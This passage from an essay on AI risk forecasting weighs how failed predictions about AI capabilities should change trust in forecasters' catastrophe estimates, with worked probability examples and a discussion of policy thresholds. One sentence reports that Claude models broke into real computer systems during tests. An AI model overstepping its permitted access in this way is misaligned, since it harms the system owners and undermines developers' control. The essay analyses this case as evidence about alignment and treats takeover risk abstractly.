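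Despite these misses, Erdil correctly predicted that AI would not soon be good at ordinary jobs even if it could do impressive mathematics. He argued that most work depends on carrying out plans and adapting when circumstances change. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and expects much faster progress than Erdil does, agrees about today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

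Erdil's view of the near future shows how a low estimate of risk can depend on a forecast. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI might soon improve itself so fast that ten years of progress takes six months, without any increase in computing power. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose both thought that such an explosion would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Using 15% for Erdil, their estimates of catastrophe by this route would be:

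- Erdil: 15% × 30% = 4.5%
- Kokotajlo: at least 50% × 30% = 15%

If the explosion began, Erdil's estimate should rise to 30%. His reassurance about the next few years therefore depends heavily on his forecast that it won't begin by then. That forecast hasn't failed yet, but his mistakes about mathematics and revenue are some reason to trust it less. The two men also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and whether it matters that today's models mostly seem nice, and evidence about olympiad medals and revenue can't settle those disagreements.

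Part of their disagreement will soon be testable. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI by then to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, and objected to treating AI as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will mostly determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new medicines, but companies must still test them on patients for years.

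Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't refute this position. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and the results could show that they are wrong.

The medicine example is less reassuring about AI companies themselves. A drug company with better software must still run clinical trials, but an AI company can use a better model in its own research the day it has one. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that the obstacles are weaker inside AI companies. If Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about those obstacles, society may have less time to build the defences they recommend, which don't depend on alignment alone.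 They call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected of these defences.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that people like the original argument mainly because they want it to be true. Many of them probably do want that, but their wanting it isn't evidence against the argument, just as a pessimist's love of drama isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### People who expect fast progress and little danger

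Some people with low estimates of AI risk have made no failed forecast that could count against those estimates. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, estimated a 1% chance of a catastrophic takeover, partly because developers have access to every part of a neural network. Developers will still have that access even if models improve twice as fast as Belrose and Pope expected.

People who expected alignment to be manageable should gain or lose credibility on evidence of how well developers can control their models. We shouldn't trust them less because other sceptics thought AI would stall. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems during tests are more relevant than any mathematics score, because their developers had the kind of access that Belrose and Pope describe and still didn't prevent the break-ins. Repeated failures that developers couldn't correct would refute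 a 1% estimate of takeover, though a single kind of failure doesn't.

Speed could still matter if it left developers too little time to use their access to their models. An optimist who thinks researchers can fix each problem as it appears should say how long a fix takes. If each fix takes a year, and new models bring new problems every three months, fast progress is relevant to the estimate of risk.

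### Whether anyone's probability should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should use estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, whoever provides them. They argue that a liberal government should be able to explain its policies to people who are burdened by them and may reject the reasons. If it banned the open release of powerful AI models, for example, citing a forecaster's 10% estimate would not, in their view, explain the ban to the companies and users affected.

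A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other animals can't show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. A forecaster could also use a reliable model, as scientists do with asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. Nobody has an equivalent model of AI progress and government.

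That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. A quarter of superforecasters gave estimates at least a hundred times lower than 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They add that under scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens can be unlimited, so a forecaster who is unsure should choose a number near the top of their range.

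That last point is only partly about bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, even if no one will score the forecast. The average is about half the higher figure because the lower one adds almost nothing. Selection can also work the other way, since people who consider AI overhyped have little reason to spend months studying how it might kill everyone. The argument about missing evidence counts against a confident estimate of 0.1% as much as against a confident estimate of 25%.

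One commenter on the essay about the AI bubble made a common defence of acting on uncertain warnings, arguing that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify what effective altruists spend on it. Another replied that the money could have gone to nuclear disarmament, and that some supposed safety policies, such as racing China to build AI, could make the world more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how anyone knows that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and not 0.01%, which the first commenter doesn't answer.

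A better reply is that governments can't avoid making some judgement about the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above:

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the risk is below 0.1%, even if it refuses to state a number. That figure rests on a guess that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and the government would need much better evidence to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against expensive policies that make sense only if the risk is high than against cheap measures such as testing models and reporting accidents,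 which also help with smaller harms.

None of this depends on AI progress being slow. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor had been wrong about every benchmark since 2024, there would still be no past AI extinctions to base an estimate on. This is the clearest case of an argument about risk that still holds when a capability forecast fails.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

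Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which changes make models train more efficiently or perform better. Patel's argument depends on how well companies can measure improvement. Patel suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models showed that this measure can miss large gains in ability.

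Matthews decided to trust a group of people more, whereas Patel's main reasons are about AI itself. Patel still says that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, which was part of an earlier, more sceptical view, but has changed position on what narrow skill at AI research will lead to.

Patel's view of the risk may not have changed as much as his timelines. In the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel called timelines a big part of their disagreement about whether AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He treated how AI would behave towards people as a separate question. Someone can therefore come to expect superintelligence several years sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its behaviour.

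Earlier dates should still raise the overall estimate for anyone who thinks rapid progress is more dangerous. Take a person who accepts the median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who changes the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%:

- before: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%
- after: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

The estimate more than doubles, although the person's opinion of how dangerous each kind of progress would be has stayed the same.

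### The cost of admitting a mistake

Erdil and Patel made their errors easy to find by saying publicly what they had believed and how they had changed their minds. If readers respond by ignoring them, other people will learn to avoid clear predictions. Luu notes that Zitron once wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and made fewer dated predictions afterwards. Luu suspects this was a reaction to being wrong so often. The essay on the AI bubble commits to no date, since its author says the crash might come in six months or three years, or "who knows".

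Even a very good forecaster will make mistakes. Someone with an 80% chance of being right on each of ten independent predictions has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Judging people by their mistakes therefore favours those who made no predictions, as Ngo objected when Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's mistakes.

The weighting rule can have a similar effect, depending on how it treats people who made no forecast. For example, three people start with equal weights. One gave a 60% chance to something that then happened, one gave it 20%, and the third made no forecast. If we treat the third as having said 40%, the average of the other two, the new weights are 50%, 17% and 33%, so the third person has twice the influence of the one who said 20%. If we treat the third as having said 20%, the new weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the third person no longer has more influence than the second. That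 would be unfair to someone who never discussed AI, but it is reasonable for a commentator who makes confident claims and refuses to put numbers on them.

Keeping score is worthwhile even if it discourages some forecasters, because people otherwise exaggerate their own records. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% did. The annual State of AI Report is a better model, since it publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. How good a full hit rate of 48% is depends on how bold the predictions were, which readers could judge if each prediction came with a probability.

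Believers in fast progress need the same scrutiny. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the time came, he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies. When pressed, he said it was true of many teams but not everywhere. That is a much narrower claim than the original, a fair objection raised in the essay on the AI bubble. Readers who excuse Amodei for being early but treat Erdil's errors as disqualifying are favoring the forecaster whose conclusion they like.

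Audiences may also reward certainty more than accuracy. Luu quotes Michał Zalewski, a computer security researcher, who thinks the easiest way to build a following is to take crisp, strong positions. A sceptic with a large audience could therefore have more to lose by admitting an error than by repeating it.

Lowering a sceptic's weight can even have the wrong effect if the sceptic has already revised their estimate. The table shows the result of pooling the estimate of the imaginary sceptic who doubted AGI with another forecaster's 10%, first with half the weight on the sceptic and then with a fifth.

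| | Sceptic has half the weight | Sceptic has a fifth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic still says 1% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Sceptic now says 18% | 14% | 11.6% |

Giving less weight to a sceptic who has admitted the mistake lowers the pooled estimate, even though the mistake was to underestimate how likely AI was to become dangerous. Getting the sceptic to revise also raises the pooled estimate more than reducing their weight could, since ignoring their old 1% estimate completely would raise it only to 10%.
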